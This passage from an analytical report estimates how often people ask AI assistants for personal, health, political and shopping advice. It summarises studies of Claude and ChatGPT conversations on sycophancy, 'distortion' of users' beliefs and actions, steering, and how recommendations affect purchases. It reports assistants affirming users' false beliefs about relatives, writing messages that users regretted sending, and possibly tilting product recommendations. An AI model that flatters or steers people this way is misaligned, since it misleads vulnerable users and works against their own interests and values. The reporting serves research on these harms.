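Anthropic examined a million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026. About 6% of them sought personal advice, such as whether to take a job or leave a partner, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*. Of these conversations, 27% were about health, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance.

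*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) uses the full ChatGPT histories of 300 people, who requested them under their right of access in European data protection law and then donated them. The histories contain 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. Because people donated their histories afterwards, knowing about the study can't have influenced most of what they wrote.

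| Subject | Personal advice, as a share of all Claude conversations | Share of conversations in the donated ChatGPT histories |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 1.6% | 10.1% |
| Careers | 1.6% | – |
| Relationships | 0.7% | – |
| Finance | 0.7% | 9.4% |
| Mental health | – | 5.7% |

The columns differ so much mainly because the studies counted different things. Anthropic counted only requests for guidance about the user's own life, and programmers use Claude heavily. Karnam and colleagues counted any conversation about health, and recruited only people with at least 100 conversations.

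It is harder to tell how often people ask about purchases. According to Analytics Vidhya's *How People are Figuring Out Life With Claude*, Anthropic's list of subjects included consumer advice, but it was not among the four largest. It must have made up less than 11% of the personal advice, or under 0.7% of all conversations. Anthropic may not have counted questions like which vacuum cleaners have the best filters as personal advice, so the share of shopping questions could be higher.

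The closest figure for politics comes from the experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which 0.74% of conversations concerned the approaching midterm elections. About the same share of Claude conversations sought advice on relationships. Political conversations are therefore not negligible in number, at least among registered voters just before an election. If politics resembles health, the share of voters who ask an assistant about an election at least once will be several times higher than the share of conversations about it.

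These records also provide a rough check on the numbers of decisions assumed in the earlier examples. The people who donated their histories averaged 461 conversations over 714 days, or about 235 a year, of which around 24 were about health. OpenAI's figure of 40 million people a day asking about health comes to 14.6 billion questions a year, or about 16 for each of the 900 million weekly users it had then. The health example assumed only two per user. At that example's invented rate of one delayed treatment for every 500,000 questions, ChatGPT's users would have about 29,000 delayed treatments a year.

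The shopping example, by contrast, probably overestimated the loss. It used 50 advised purchases a year, which would be a fifth of a heavy user's conversations and twice as many as she has about health, the most common topic. Shopping questions could be spread across topics such as travel and cooking, but 10 advised purchases a year still seems more realistic. The yearly loss for 100 million users would then be $60 million instead of $300 million.

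Anthropic's automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the personal advice conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships (quoted in Willison, 2026). Sycophantic relationship advice therefore made up about 0.18% of all Claude conversations (0.06 × 0.12 × 0.25). At the same rates, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would give such advice about 180,000 times a day.

### Distortion in 1.5 million Claude conversations

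Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, looked for more serious problems in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model first removed irrelevant ones, such as those that were purely technical. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for three kinds of distortion in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe.

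| Kind of distortion | What the model looked for | How it might arise in the quarrel between sisters |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | The user could come to hold false beliefs | The assistant confirms that the sister is plotting against her |
| Value judgment | The user leaves moral judgments to the assistant | She asks whether she is a bad person and accepts the verdict |
| Action | The user hands over actions that depend on her values | She sends her sister a message that the assistant wrote |

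Sharma and colleagues compare this "potential" with a doctor's influence over a patient, which can distort decisions but usually serves the patient well. Someone who sends a message that an assistant wrote, for example, may have meant every word of it.

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health, about 5% of those on society and culture, and under 1% of those on software. The society and culture category is much broader than politics. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, potential for distorting reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations.

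At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases. Sharma and colleagues consider 100 million a conservative assumption. The rate could be quite different on another assistant. About 40% of the Claude conversations were about software, where problems are rare, so an assistant that people use more for personal matters might have a higher rate.

The count of severe cases is also sensitive to small errors. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up two-thirds of the 0.076%. In a check, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings, but this doesn't show how often it wrongly rated a moderate case as severe.

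In most of the conversations that risked distorting the user's view of reality, the assistant agreed too readily with what the user already believed, and it rarely invented facts. The most common subject was what someone else was thinking or feeling, as in the quarrel with the sister. Users often built on each confirmation, and the distortion tended to grow during the conversation. The records can't show how much of this the assistant caused, since many users arrived with the belief and might have kept it anyway.

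Users showed signs of having adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and of having acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users had sent messages that the assistant wrote and immediately regretted it. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are higher, because they could detect only people who mentioned the consequences in the same conversation.

They also found that about one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. The more vulnerable or dependent the user seemed, the more often the conversation showed potential for distortion. This supports the idea that harm is concentrated in a small group, although Ibrahim and colleagues found no evidence of this in their experiment. However, the same model rated both vulnerability and distortion from the same text, so a distressed tone may have raised both ratings.

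The study's main limitation for the comparison with political persuasion is that it largely leaves out small-scale steering. It classed ordinary sycophancy, such as a remark that merely takes the user's side, as mild, and the 8% and 5% figures include only moderate and severe cases.

### What users reward

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average. Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief were also rated above average, which suggests that the users didn't realise the belief was false. Ratings were below average when the user had acted and showed regret.

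These ratings support the finding by Cheng and colleagues that people prefer agreement. Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training would reinforce the problem. Developers often train an assistant with a preference model, which predicts which of several answers people would prefer. The researchers wrote 360 prompts likely to elicit distorting answers, generated 32 answers to each and let a preference model choose the best. Its choices contained about as many distorting answers as a random selection would have, so on these prompts it did little to correct or worsen the problem.

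The share of rated conversations with potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this reflected changes in the models, in who uses them or in who rates conversations.

### Following the assistant's lead

Karnam and colleagues define an attempt at steering narrowly, as a reply that ends with a question, a suggestion or a request for information. Users followed the model's lead in 18.3% of turns (a turn is one message and its reply) and did not follow it in 24.6%. The other 57.1% of turns contained no attempt. Users therefore followed 43% of the attempts.

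The fact that a user followed such a suggestion is poor evidence of harm. If an assistant asks whether the user's flat has carpets and she answers, the study counts her as successfully steered, although her answer probably gets her a better vacuum cleaner. The study counts no steering attempt when the assistant lists a sponsor's vacuum cleaner first and ends without a question. The 18.3% therefore includes a lot of helpful conversation and misses most of the steering that matters for everyday advice.

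Not following a suggestion is equally weak evidence of resistance, because a user who ignores the closing question and asks about something else may have accepted every recommendation in the reply. The labels, which GPT-4o assigned, are also unreliable. They were right about 75% of the time in a check of 50 conversations, so labeling errors could easily explain the gap between 18.3% and 24.6%.

After OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of conversations in which the user followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50%. Longer conversations may explain part of the increase, because they give users more chances to follow a suggestion. Even so, a change in a model can alter how millions of conversations develop without any user choosing the change.

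### Turning advice down

Consumers reject about six in ten products that AI shopping assistants suggest, according to research described in *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026). How much resistance this second-hand figure shows depends on what counts as a rejection. Someone who buys one of four suggested vacuum cleaners has rejected 75% of the suggestions but still bought a product the assistant recommended.

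Shoppers seem to react to obvious mistakes. Home of Direct Commerce's *7 in 10 consumers give up on AI shopping tools* describes a survey of 2,000 British and American consumers, in which 69% of those who had received irrelevant suggestions said they had given up on an assistant and searched elsewhere. Nosto, a company that sells shopping software, commissioned the survey. A slightly tilted recommendation is still relevant, so this reaction offers little protection against it.

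People are also wary of letting AI choose for them. In a survey of 322 Americans, Gartner (2026) found that only 31% would let AI narrow their options for household supplies, and 28% for electronics. But people may not act the way they say they would. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, cites a July 2026 survey of 2,338 American adults in which 57.5% of AI users said they had bought something on a chatbot's recommendation. The same proportion said they had decided against a purchase because of what a chatbot told them, so a tilt could also work by discouraging people from buying a rival product.

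Such answers probably overstate the assistant's influence, since most of the control group in the British advice trial also said they had followed its advice. They also can't show how often a conversation leads to a purchase. If each shopping conversation has a probability q of leading to one, the chance of at least one purchase in m conversations is 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ. That chance is about 57% for eight conversations at 10% each, and also for 42 conversations at 2% each.

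### From advice to purchase

Conversation logs seldom show whether an assistant influenced a purchase, because people rarely come back to say what they bought. Tannenbaum, who works for a company that helps brands appear in AI answers, examined 317 real conversations and found 67 in which someone wanted help with a purchase, usually a hotel stay. The assistant suggested options in 52 of them. Only 18 included a later message about the same purchase, and none of those users reported buying anything or giving up. One user rejected the suggested hotels as too expensive and too far away, but may have booked another.

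An AI model selected and labelled these conversations, and they are not a representative sample. If a conversation ends with a recommendation, the log doesn't record whether the user bought the product.

Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *From Prompt to Purchase*, linked people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to their web browsing. They looked at cases where an assistant recommended a brand that the user had not recently searched for or visited. For each person, they compared the week after the recommendation with earlier weeks.

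| Action within a week | Earlier weeks | After the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for the brand on Google | 2.9% | 7.2% |
| Visited the brand's website | 3.1% | 5.5% |
| Visited a shop's page for the brand | 0.8% | 1.8% |

Searches for competing brands that the same answers did not mention rose much less, by 0.6 percentage points, which makes it unlikely that the users were simply shopping more that week. Brands that the assistant mentioned but did not recommend gained less than half as much as recommended ones.

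An increase of 1 point in visits to shop pages is close to the nudge units' average of 1.4 points and far below the effects in the e-book experiment. But these results are hard to compare, because the browsing data contain no purchases and leave out shop pages whose addresses don't name the brand. The increase also reflects the whole effect of a recommendation, so a slight change in its wording would presumably have a smaller effect. Both researchers work for a company that measures how AI affects brands, and they did not publish how many people were in the study.

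They also can't rule out that some users already had the brand in mind, perhaps because a friend had praised it, and would have looked it up anyway. Researchers could address this by having an assistant recommend one of two equally suitable machines at random, then comparing their sales. That would require both the assistant's logs and the shops' sales records, which usually belong to different companies.
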